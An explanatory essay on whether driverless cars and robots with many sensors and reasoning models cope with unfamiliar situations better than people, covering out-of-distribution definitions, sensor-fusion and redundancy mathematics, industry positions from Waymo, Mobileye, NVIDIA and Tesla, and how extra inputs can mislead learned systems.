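# Can AI with many sensors handle unfamiliar situations better than people?

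## What would count as generalising better than a human?

Driverless cars and household robots learn much of what they do from recorded examples, and they eventually encounter situations the examples did not cover. Some engineers expect a machine with enough kinds of sensor, and some ability to reason about their signals, to handle these situations better than a person does. Others doubt that the problem is a lack of sensors.

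A self-driving car approaching a motorway lane closed by a road crew can detect every cone with its cameras and locate each one to within a few centimetres with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The car still has to work out that a slanting row of cones ends the lane, that the gaps are not openings even if they are wide enough to drive through, and that the tarmac beyond is empty because people are about to work on it. Seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between such cones in May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form submitted to the US road-safety regulator, Waymo attributed this to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both.

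### Terms

A system's training distribution is the range of situations behind its training data and how often each occurs. For a self-driving car, most of these are ordinary driving, while a closed lane in the rain at three in the morning may be rare or absent. A situation is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. A van in a shade of green that no training image contained is not OOD, because the shade makes no difference to driving. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) urge roboticists to consider how well the whole machine copes with OOD conditions, since a learned part never works in isolation. For example, a cone detector may recognise cones like those in its training data while the car as a whole cannot handle the situation.

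Generalisation is a looser word. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three uses of it in AI and cognitive science: the process of forming a general rule from examples; the resulting rule, category or model; and the application of that rule to new cases. For the car at the cones, these would be its training, the finished network, and what it does in the next four seconds. Comparisons with people are nearly always about the third, though people and machines also differ in the first two. According to the paper, people tend to end up with concepts and rules, and machines with statistical patterns.

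The mathematics of learning covers familiar cases much better than unfamiliar ones. If a model is trained on enough examples from a distribution P, theory can limit how often it will get new examples from P wrong. That limit no longer applies when the examples come from a different distribution Q, and Ilievski and colleagues point out in their survey that no guarantee exists for that situation in general. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible distribution, with no prior knowledge. A learner can therefore be better than others at unfamiliar cases only in a particular world that its built-in assumptions happen to suit. People have many such assumptions about objects, causes and other people, some from evolution and some from experience, and this is the main reason Ilievski and colleagues give for expecting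 people to cope well. They conclude from the literature that people are robust to out-of-distribution cases and statistical learners are not, but their survey includes no head-to-head test of its own.

Embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a car or a robot arm, so each action changes what its sensors pick up next. One common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and language and outputs movements. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, write such a system as π(a | o, l), which means that it assigns a probability to each possible action a, given an image observation o and an instruction l. Gemini Robotics On-Device, one of the VLAs they used, receives four camera views, an instruction, and the robot's joint positions. A reasoning model is a language model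 that writes out intermediate steps before it answers or, in a car or robot, acts.

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. Lidar and radar both measure distance, and radar, which uses radio waves, also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, a microphone measures changes in air pressure, and a touch sensor measures force where the robot touches an object. Engineers call each kind of signal a "modality" and use "sensor fusion" to mean combining several modalities into one estimate or decision.

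### Three kinds of unfamiliar

Sensory shift here means that a familiar situation produces unfamiliar signals. Examples are a known road in fog, or a robot reaching for the usual mug while steam from the kettle clouds its camera. The causes vary by sensor. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a catalogue of difficult driving scenes, lists dirt on the lens and overexposure for cameras, and interference for radar.

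The closed lane is different because it involves semantic novelty. The car receives the signals clearly but has not encountered what they mean for how it should act. A household example is a strip of masking tape across a freshly varnished worktop. The robot sees the tape and the worktop, but it has to understand that it must not put anything there until tomorrow.

Compositional novelty means familiar parts in a combination that training did not include. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from the best-known example, which came from Tesla drivers. A truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights to be installed somewhere, and the car behind it detected a stream of traffic lights. A household example would be a robot that has learned to unzip lunch bags and to put lemons on plates, and now has to get a lemon out of a zipped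 lunch bag.

These categories overlap. Elhafsi and colleagues call the truck a "semantic anomaly", which they define as a tricky combination of observations that are individually in distribution, so their term covers both meaning and composition. The cones could also count as one, since cones, lanes and gaps are each familiar on their own. But a type of road sign the system has never encountered is new in meaning without being an odd combination, so the two terms are worth keeping separate. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) instead sorts changes by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot must move, and one new object can affect all three.

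An extra sensor can help directly with what *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) calls a covariate corner case, such as new weather or lighting. A driving system never has the street scene x itself, only S(x), the scene as sensor S renders it, together with a label y that gives its meaning. The paper defines a corner case as a pair of signal and label whose probability in the training data is close to zero. In a covariate corner case, the signal is improbable but the label is ordinary. Whether the signal is improbable can depend on the sensor. In fog, a radar's signal may look much as it always does, so the same scene can be out of distribution (OOD) for the camera and routine for the radar.

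In a semantic corner case, the object's label has a probability near zero because training did not include that kind of object. A second sensor provides another clear view, but the system still can't identify the object. The extra sensor might help a little, since a thermal camera can show that an unknown shape is warm and probably alive.

Extra sensors help indirectly with compositional novelty. Perception errors are commonly caught by checking whether camera and lidar agree, but Elhafsi and colleagues observe that such checks cover the correctness of individual components, not the reasoning of the whole system. Behind a truck carrying traffic lights, camera and lidar would correctly agree that there is a traffic light ahead. When the researchers recreated scenes like this in a driving simulator, along with stop signs printed on billboards, the car stopped somewhere unsafe in every scene,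 such as the middle of a junction. The simulated car had only one camera, so radar might still have helped. It would have shown that the lights were moving at the truck's speed, but this is useful only to a system that already knows traffic lights stay in place.

Schmidt and colleagues also set aside cases in which the current signals lack the necessary context. Their example is the rule to drive slowly past parked cars because a child may step out. There may be nothing to sense until the child appears, so the caution has to come from prior knowledge or from what happened a moment earlier.

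### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a person and a machine each face a million driving situations, of which 1% are unfamiliar to both. The numbers are invented.

| | Failures in 990,000 familiar situations | Failures in 10,000 unfamiliar situations | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 990 (0.1%) | 200 (2%) | 1,190 |
| Machine | 99 (0.01%) | 500 (5%) | 599 |

On average the machine does better, with half as many failures as the person. In unfamiliar situations alone it does worse, with 500 failures to the person's 200. Its failure rate also rises more between familiar and unfamiliar situations, by 4.99 percentage points compared with 1.9 for the person. A company could truthfully advertise this machine as twice as safe as a human driver, even though it fails two and a half times as often when something unusual happens.

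The average failure rate also depends on how common unfamiliar situations are. If u is the share of situations that are unfamiliar, f the failure rate in familiar ones and g the failure rate in unfamiliar ones, the average is (1 − u)f + ug. With the rates in the table, the machine loses its lead once u passes about 2.9%. Moving the same machine to a city with more roadworks could raise u enough for this to happen, while keeping it on well-mapped streets in good weather would lower u.

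The drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar settings is the easiest of the three measures to misread. A driver who is equally terrible everywhere has no drop. The comparison can also depend on how the drop is calculated. If a machine's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2% and a person's from 1% to 4%, the machine's rises less in percentage points (1.9 against 3) but more as a multiple (twentyfold against fourfold), even though the machine fails less often in both settings. The drop is still useful because it helps show whether a skill carries over or was tied to the conditions of training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that one image classifier was 99.8% accurate on clean photographs and 24.6% accurate on the same sort of photographs with patches of other images stuck over them, a fall that could not be predicted from the clean score alone.

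Comparing AI and human performance only on unfamiliar situations best fits the engineers' dispute. This is also the hardest comparison to make, because somebody has to decide which situations are unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

It used to be easy to tell whether a test image was unfamiliar to an image classifier. Researchers trained the network on a curated set of clean photographs, then tested it on copies with added blur or noise, knowing that the training set contained neither. ImageNet-C was for years the standard test of this kind. Current vision models learn from hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, and Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures in one such collection, LAION-400M. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included many similar images.

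The researchers therefore invented six distortions so artificial that they would hardly appear on the web, then gathered evidence that these were further from the training data. On one measure of distance between image collections, computed from features a neural network extracts, the new test was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. Models also did worse on the new test, which the researchers count as a sign of unfamiliarity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

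They also trained the classifier from the example above on about 336,000 images with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the patched photographs, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on photographs rebuilt as mosaics of smaller pictures. The test images were no longer OOD, although they were the same images as before. Schmidt and colleagues hold as a general rule that a case stops being a corner case once it is in the training data, however strange it looks to a person. They mention an older classification that lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that drive only in traffic jams.

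The problem is worse for language models, because developers seldom publish their training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the older tests had leaked into its training data. In robotics, "unseen" is a vague term. Gao and colleagues note that an unseen kitchen may differ from the training kitchens in its whole layout or only in the colour of the countertop. They propose a stricter rule and illustrate it with the task of putting a lemon on a plate. If a training demonstration matches the test in both appearance and the movement required, the test is in distribution. If the best match shares only the movement, for example because the table has extra clutter, the robot has to generalise visually. If no demonstration contains the right movement, because the lemon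 and plate are in new positions, the robot has to generalise in behaviour.

The rule is hard to apply, even with access to the training data. Gao and colleagues built a tool that retrieves the demonstrations most similar to a test. It then uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to compare them with the test. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool correctly categorised 92.5% of simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 55.2% of dress-folding tasks, where the differences are subtle.

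People have no training data set that we could search to check whether a situation is new to them. A driver who has never met this particular lane closure has still stood behind ropes in museums, stepped round wet-floor signs, and probably run between cones at school, so it is unclear whether the closed lane counts as familiar. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear meaning for people, because they lack a finite, controlled training distribution. They therefore measure it by its effect on people's accuracy. For each kind and strength of image distortion, they take people's average accuracy in log-odds, subtract the average for undistorted images, and divide by the spread of scores on the undistorted images. The further the result falls below zero, the further OOD the images are for humans.

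This measure puts every distortion on one scale, and 58 of the 65 conditions Xu and colleagues examined differed measurably from clean images. But it equates unfamiliarity with difficulty. An image can be hard because the viewer has seen nothing like it or because blur has wiped out the information. At the far end of the scale, where people do no better than guessing, Xu and colleagues suspect that little recognisable is left. The measure would also miss anything strange that people handle without effort, which is the ability in dispute.

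Highly artificial images partly avoid this problem, since neither the model nor the volunteer is likely to have seen them before. But they are less realistic, and how someone sorts photographs chopped into mosaics is weak evidence of how they would respond to a row of traffic cones.

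## Why might more sensors and reasoning help with the unfamiliar?

The case for more sensors comes mainly from companies that build driverless cars. No single company makes all of it, but put together it has five premises:

1. Information: an extra signal can only help a decision-maker who knows how to use it.
2. Complementarity: conditions that blind one kind of sensor leave another working.
3. Precision: several measurements of the same thing, properly combined, are better than the best one alone.
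4. Redundancy: sensors that fail for different reasons seldom fail together.
5. Reasoning: a model that reasons can break a new situation into parts it already knows, and can draw on what people have written about similar ones.

If all five are true, a machine should be able to beat a person in situations that are new to both.

The arguments about information and precision are standard mathematics. Waymo relies most on complementarity and redundancy, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls having several kinds of sensor "indispensable". Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, designed its self-driving system around redundancy. The chipmaker NVIDIA is the main advocate of reasoning.

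Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that people drive with just their eyes and that cameras might be enough to roughly match them. But in a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he says that for a car meant to be much safer than a person, weak sensing gives a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". His claim is about average safety, not unfamiliar situations in particular.

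### What an extra signal is worth

Emerson (2016), in *Artificial intelligence needs smart senses to be useful*, gives the example of a robot that compares its laser readings with a map of a building. The readings rule out Hall A but fit Halls B and C equally well. A camera that could read the sign on the wall would show which of the two halls the robot is in.

Decision theory makes this general. Let S be the signals a machine receives, y the true state of the world, a an action and L(a, y) the cost of taking that action in that state. The Bayes risk is the lowest average cost that any decision rule can achieve with those signals:

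R(S) = E_S [ min_a E( L(a, y) | S ) ]

R(S) is the lowest expected loss the machine can achieve for each possible value of the signal S, averaged over those values. If the machine gains a second signal T, then R(S, T) ≤ R(S). The machine can always ignore T, so the best rule using both signals cannot be worse than the best rule using S alone.

Suppose a camera shows a dark patch on the road, which is a shadow nine times out of ten and a burst tyre the tenth. A needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm and hitting the tyre does 100. (All these numbers are invented.) With only the camera, the best rule is to stop every time, which does 0.9 units of harm on average. If the car also has a lidar that classifies the patch as flat or raised and is right 95% of the time, the best rule is to stop only when the lidar detects something raised, and the average harm falls to 0.545 units.

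The guarantee holds only if the machine uses the true probabilities. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list dark and absorbent materials among the things lidar detects poorly, because they reflect too little of the laser pulse. If the tyres on this road are blacker than those in the training data, the lidar might mistake half of them for something flat. A car that still treats the lidar as 95% reliable will drive into those tyres, and its average penalty will rise to about 5, more than five times the penalty with the camera alone. An ideal decision-maker would know about the change and go back to stopping every time.

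A learned system gets its probabilities from its training data, so they are least reliable in situations unlike that data. The theorem shows that the extra signal can help even then, but not that a trained network will use it well.

### Fog, darkness and glare

The sixth-generation Waymo car has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). It combines different types of sensors for a physical reason.

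A camera only records the light that reaches it, and at night there may be too little. Headlights help with road signs and lane paint, which reflect light well, but much less with a pedestrian in a dark coat. A low sun floods part of the image, hiding anything in front of it. Lidar and radar send out their own signals and measure what comes back, so they work as well at midnight as at noon. Dolgov says they also work as well when the car is heading into a blinding sunset.

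Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. Visible light and the infrared light of a lidar have much shorter wavelengths than that, so the droplets scatter both. The camera's picture loses contrast. The lidar's pulse has to cross the fog twice, out and back, and some of it may bounce off the droplets and register as an object that is not there. Car radar usually works at 77 to 79 gigahertz, a wavelength of nearly 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the size of a droplet, so the waves pass through the fog almost undisturbed. But the long wavelength also makes radar's picture coarse, and Possenti and colleagues describe how echoes off roadside structures can produce ghost targets.

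The evidence on dust is less clear. Future Transport-News reports that lidar may still detect objects behind dust that a camera can't see through. However, Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes dust hiding the road from both camera and lidar in the 2004 and 2005 desert races for driverless cars held by DARPA, the US military research agency. In Miller's account, radar could still detect metal obstacles. The thickness of the dust probably explains the difference between the two reports on lidar.

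All this supports complementarity as an answer to sensory shift. Miller mentions a case that shows how far it goes, in which a Waymo taxi was caught in dense fog in San Francisco. The car did not complete the trip, but it found a safe place to pull over. However, radar cannot show the colour of a traffic light or what a sign says, and lidar is little better. Waymo says its cars use cameras to read signs and lights. The other sensors therefore offer little backup for the information that most often carries meaning.

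### How much precision a second sensor adds

Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to the car in front. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the typical sizes of those errors (their standard deviations) are σ₁ for the camera and σ₂ for the radar. The combined estimate gives the camera a weight w and the radar the rest, 1 − w. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

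w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

To find the best weight, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, so w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

This is the same as weighting each sensor in proportion to 1/σ², so engineers call it inverse-variance weighting. People combine some of their senses in much the same way.

If a camera has a typical error of 2 m and a radar has one of 1 m, their variances are 4 and 1, so the camera gets a weight of 0.2 and the radar gets 0.8. If the camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 52 m and the radar measures it as 49 m, the combined estimate is 49.6 m. Its variance is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, which makes the typical error 0.89 m. Adding the less accurate camera therefore reduces the typical error by about a tenth compared with the radar alone.

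Using the wrong weights can increase the error by more than this. A plain average of the two readings has a typical error of 1.12 m, which is worse than using the radar alone. If fog pushes the camera's error up to 10 m and the system keeps the old weights, the combined error is about 2.2 m, more than twice that of the radar alone. The best weights also depend on whether the sensors' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for this camera is zero.

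Precision is probably the least important of the five premises for unfamiliar situations. A car could measure the positions of the cones more exactly and still not detect that the lane is closed.

### How often two sensors fail together

Redundancy could bring far larger gains. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss one obstacle in a million (1,000 × 1,000).

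This assumes that the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, which nearly doubles the false alarms if those are also rare and independent. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous on a fast road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach, therefore proposes three systems and a majority vote. If their failures are independent, at least two of the three would miss an obstacle about three times in a million.

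Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that in ordinary sensor fusion, where all the sensors feed a single model of the surroundings, they complement each other but do not back each other up. Mobileye instead built one development fleet that drove on cameras alone and another that drove on radar and lidar alone, aiming to combine the two systems in one car. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, he writes that the chance of both phones crashing at once is in all likelihood "the product of the probabilities" for each.

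Shashua wants such low failure rates for commercial as well as ethical reasons. He estimates that human drivers in the United States have an injury crash about once every 50,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours daily. If the cars were ten times as safe as people, the fleet would still have one such crash every day. He concludes that they need to be 1,000 times as safe, with one failure in 50 million hours. If failures are independent, two systems could together reach that rate even if each failed once in about 7,000 hours, roughly seven times as often as a human driver.

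It would also greatly reduce testing. Engineers could check each system separately on a modest amount of data instead of waiting for failures that occur once in 50 million hours.

The trouble is shared causes. Suppose that 5% of each system's failures come from something that defeats both at once. With one miss in 1,000 each, the shared cause alone makes both miss together once in 20,000 times. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general rule. If each system fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

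P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, this comes to 0.000051, or about one in 20,000. The second system makes the car twenty times less likely to miss the obstacle, rather than a thousand times, but that is still well worth having. A third system with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures would remain.

The same 5% would raise the crash rate of Mobileye's fleet even more. Two systems that each fail once in 7,000 hours would fail together about once in 141,000 hours, roughly three times Shashua's figure for people. The 100,000 robotaxis would have three or four crashes a day.

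Mobileye's engineers allowed for this in their 2017 paper, which requires only approximate independence: joint failures can be at most c times as common as the product of the separate rates. In the example with one miss in 1,000, c would be 51. The engineers give physical reasons to expect a low value. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects may confuse radar but not cameras. They concede that fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss real objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, so the two would not make the same mistake.

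This is plausible, but it is based on how sensors work, not on measurements. MacSurfer's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* quotes Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who found it "hard to believe" that the failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed. Another analyst in the article adds that the software joining the two systems can have its own faults.

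Gottschalk and colleagues used toy problems to test how independent neural networks' errors are. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, or photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was a little over 0.7. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, and changing a network's design made almost no difference. To imitate different sensors, the researchers then showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25.

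The result supports using different sensors, since different views reduced shared errors far more than different networks did. But at a correlation of 0.25, two systems that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss the same obstacle about once in 4,000. The exact figure is not a reliable estimate for cars, because these networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30% of images, and two angles on a digit differ much less than a camera and a radar do.

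Redundancy is also hard to use as a substitute for testing. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Possenti and colleagues say that some faults can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another, timestamps that drift out of step, and a crash in the software that passes on the data. In unfamiliar situations, though, the most important shared cause of failure may be the situation itself. Miller points out that lidar and radar detect a solid object whatever it looks like and however rarely anyone has seen one, so redundancy should help a car avoid hitting a strange object. Redundancy helps much less when the car has to work out what an unfamiliar scene means. If neither system's training included a lane closed in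 a particular way, both may misread it for the same reason.

### Breaking a new situation into known parts

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in a January 2026 speech (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*) that reasoning can help cars handle the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. He was introducing Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model for cars that explains what it will do and why in a written reasoning trace. Huang said that nobody can collect examples of all these situations in every country, but that each one very likely breaks down into smaller situations that are "quite normal".

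Some invented numbers show why this is attractive. Suppose a road scene combines one of 30 kinds of place, one of 30 kinds of object and one of 30 ways of moving. There are 27,000 combinations, and a system that has to learn each one separately will never see most of them. A system that can learn the parts and recombine them directly addresses this compositional novelty, because it needs to master only 90 things.

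The claim also relies on what models learn from text. According to NVIDIA's *What Is Reasoning VLA?*, reasoning VLA models first train on internet-scale language and images, and only later learn to produce actions. A model may therefore have read highway codes, accident reports and complaints about roadworks before it controls a car. At the closed lane, it could in principle work out what the cones mean using this knowledge, which doesn't have to come from driving data.

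Waymo makes a more limited claim. It uses a vision-language model to supply "hints" in situations far outside the usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. But it reports that these models are too slow to control the car in real time and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so a faster system that combines the sensor data does the driving.

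The argument works only if the model recognises the parts correctly and they keep their usual meaning in the new combination. Traffic lights being carried on the back of a truck, for example, are familiar but don't direct traffic. Training on text may help here, since a model can learn from it that trucks carry things. But somebody has to have written down the relevant fact, and the model has to recall it at the right moment.

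The reasoning also has to control the action. A model can output "the lane is closed, merge left" and still steer between the cones if the part that produces the movement has learned to follow the road and makes little use of the text. *Alpamayo-R1*, the paper on NVIDIA's model, describes a language model joined to a separate component that generates the car's path. The developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to make the reasoning and the path agree. The need for this training suggests that the ability to reason does not automatically produce such agreement. The paper reports better driving in difficult cases, but a good explanation is not by itself evidence that it caused the good driving.

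NVIDIA does not rely on Alpamayo alone either. In the same speech, Huang said that nobody can know such a system is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". The car therefore also runs a simpler, conventional driving system, which takes over when a separate evaluator has little confidence in Alpamayo. This backup is sensible, but it complicates the argument for reasoning models. If confidence falls in unfamiliar situations, as it should, the car may stop using its reasoning model in the situations the model was meant for.

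### The camera-only reply

Tesla's engineers have long argued that extra sensors are the wrong answer. Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). At the same event, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told the audience that they had driven there using their eyes and brains: "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes" (Miller). He argued that people built roads, signs and traffic lights for human vision, so camera images already contain the information a driver needs, but machines lack the ability to understand it. Karpathy called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress, because it makes the easier part of the problem look like the whole.

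Cost also matters, because cheap sensors can go into many more cars, which then record many more rare events. By Miller's figures, Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to a car in 2019, while a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 of equipment. Tesla had data from over a billion miles at the time, and Waymo from about 10 million. More data would make fewer situations unfamiliar, which is useful but is not the same as handling unfamiliar ones better.

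The theorem about extra signals does not refute Karpathy's point about where engineers with limited time should look for improvement, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker.

Miller replies that people do not drive by sight alone. They hear sirens and feel the tyres lose their grip, and the human eye has separate cells for dim light that outperform a car's cameras at night. A car with only cameras may therefore have less information than a person does. Shashua wants additional sensors for reliability. Mobileye's own test car drove through Jerusalem on 12 cameras, but he told Carrier Management (2024) that a car whose driver can look away needs other sensors as backup, and that better algorithms and more computing power would not be enough.

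Miller also cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorries crossing the road. He counts them as failures of vision against a bright sky. But he also says Tesla did not remove radar from its cars until 2021 and 2022, so these cars would have had radar, and the crashes are at least as good an example of a second sensor failing to help.

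People can drive by sight, which shows that pictures contain enough information for human-level driving. But a network trained on recorded driving won't necessarily learn to extract that information, and people also drive badly in thick fog. The case for extra sensors is stronger when the picture is poor. When the picture is clear but hard to interpret, as with the cones, Karpathy's diagnosis looks right, though it leaves open whether more driving data, reasoning or something else would solve the problem.

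The companies' results cannot easily settle the dispute. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that no statistical comparison with other systems is possible, because the companies do not publish comparable safety figures. The companies also use different maps, training data and software, as well as different sensors. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, suspended operations even though its cars also had lidar and radar.

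## When do extra sensors make a learned system less reliable?

A trained network can perform worse with an extra sensor than without it, even though an extra signal never hurts an ideal decision-maker. Laboratory tests give clearer evidence of this than the companies' records, because researchers can remove one sensor and keep everything else the same.

### More signals that can change

Each new sensor is one more thing that can differ between training and use. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, makes this exact. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution a machine encounters in use, the divergence D(Q ‖ P) is the average of log(Q/P) over the situations in Q. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a first signal S and a second signal T, the chain rule is

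D(Q(S,T) ‖ P(S,T)) = D(Q(S) ‖ P(S)) + E_Q[ D(Q(T|S) ‖ P(T|S)) ]

The last term is the average change between training and use in how T behaves for a given S. It can't be negative, so adding T never reduces the difference between training and use, and usually increases it.

In the burst-tyre example, S could be the camera's signal together with the true answer (shadow or tyre). If the blacker tyres look the same to the camera as those in the training data, S has not changed, so its divergence is zero. In training, the lidar classified 95% of tyres as raised, but it classifies only 50% of the blacker ones that way, which is a divergence of 0.83 for tyres. Tyres make up a tenth of the dark patches, so adding the lidar raises the total divergence from 0 to 0.083.

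The effect on the number of mistakes is less clear. A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) shows that a classifier's error after such a shift is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the training distribution, a measure of how easily classifiers of the same type could tell the training distribution from the one in use, and the lowest combined error that any one of those classifiers could achieve on both. A new sensor can raise the second term but not lower it, as long as the classifiers are free to ignore the sensor. But it may well lower the other two, so the sum could rise or fall.

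Adding a sensor can raise the limit on a system's error without raising the error itself. A system guaranteed to make at most 30% mistakes might make 5%, while one guaranteed to make at most 20% might make 15%. Suppose a car gains a microphone and then moves to a noisier city. The divergence from its training data grows, but its steering isn't affected if the network doesn't use sound to steer. The harm comes from relying heavily on a signal that has changed. In fog, the camera's signal is already far from the training data. Adding a radar can't bring the combined signals any closer to that data, but the radar can still detect the car in front.

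### A trusted sensor that goes wrong

In the earlier example of inverse-variance weighting, a camera reading of 52 m with a weight of 0.2 and a radar reading of 49 m with a weight of 0.8 gave a combined estimate of 49.6 m to the car ahead. Now suppose that an unfamiliar reflection, perhaps off a new kind of roadside barrier, adds 10 m to the radar's reading. With the same weights, the estimate becomes

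0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 59 = 57.6 m

The radar's bias has moved the estimate by 8 m, while the camera alone is typically wrong by 2 m. At 100 km/h, a car covers 8 m in about 0.3 seconds, time it might need for braking. The combined estimate becomes worse than the camera alone once the radar's bias passes about 2.2 m, because its mean squared error is 0.8 + 0.64b² for a radar bias of b metres, and the camera's is 4. The weights come from past accuracy, so the sensor that was most accurate in training gets the most weight and adds the most error when it fails.

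Modern networks rarely use fixed weights. They use the signals themselves to calculate how to combine them, and they don't necessarily favour the radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two camera-radar networks that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore. The researchers degraded one sensor's data at a time. Degrading the camera data cut detection scores by up to about a quarter and made distance estimates much worse. Degrading the radar data cut detection scores by no more than 8% and harmed distance estimates less.

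Zhou and colleagues attribute this to designs built around the camera. Many of the networks filter the sparse radar points, or keep only those that match something in the image. This reduces the harm from a false radar reading, compared with the 10 m example, but also the benefit of a correct one. In these tests, the radar worked perfectly but could not make up for the worsening camera images. That is a concern for anyone adding radar as a backup for a blinded camera, although the researchers were imitating an attacker, and ordinary fog or glare may have different effects.

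### Learning the wrong cue

An extra input can also do harm even when every sensor works. A network may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, and each extra input may contain one.

The classic account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. The paper describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together, so the first network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. It scores well on further recordings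 of the expert. On the road, however, the light comes on only when the network itself brakes, so a network that relies on the light to decide when to brake never starts braking.

Researchers reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. The networks then needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

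De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment on the realistic streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks controlled the car, the one with the extra input averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, and covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a comparison based only on recordings would have favored the network that drove worse.

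These results are from 2019 and involved small networks, but researchers have kept finding the problem since. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied networks that receive past observations and learn to repeat their last action. A speedometer can cause a related problem. A driving network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stationary car stays stationary, because a stopped car in the recordings is usually still stopped a moment later, and then fail to pull away.

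Robots have a similar problem with the sensors that measure the position of their own joints. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that robots using these measurements relied on them too much and reproduced the movements from training. Although the measurements are accurate and can be useful, removing them raised the average success rate from 0% to 85% when the height of the task changed, and from 6% to 64% when the task moved sideways. This improvement depends on good cameras. The robots without joint measurements had two wide-angle cameras on their wrists, which showed everything relevant to the task.

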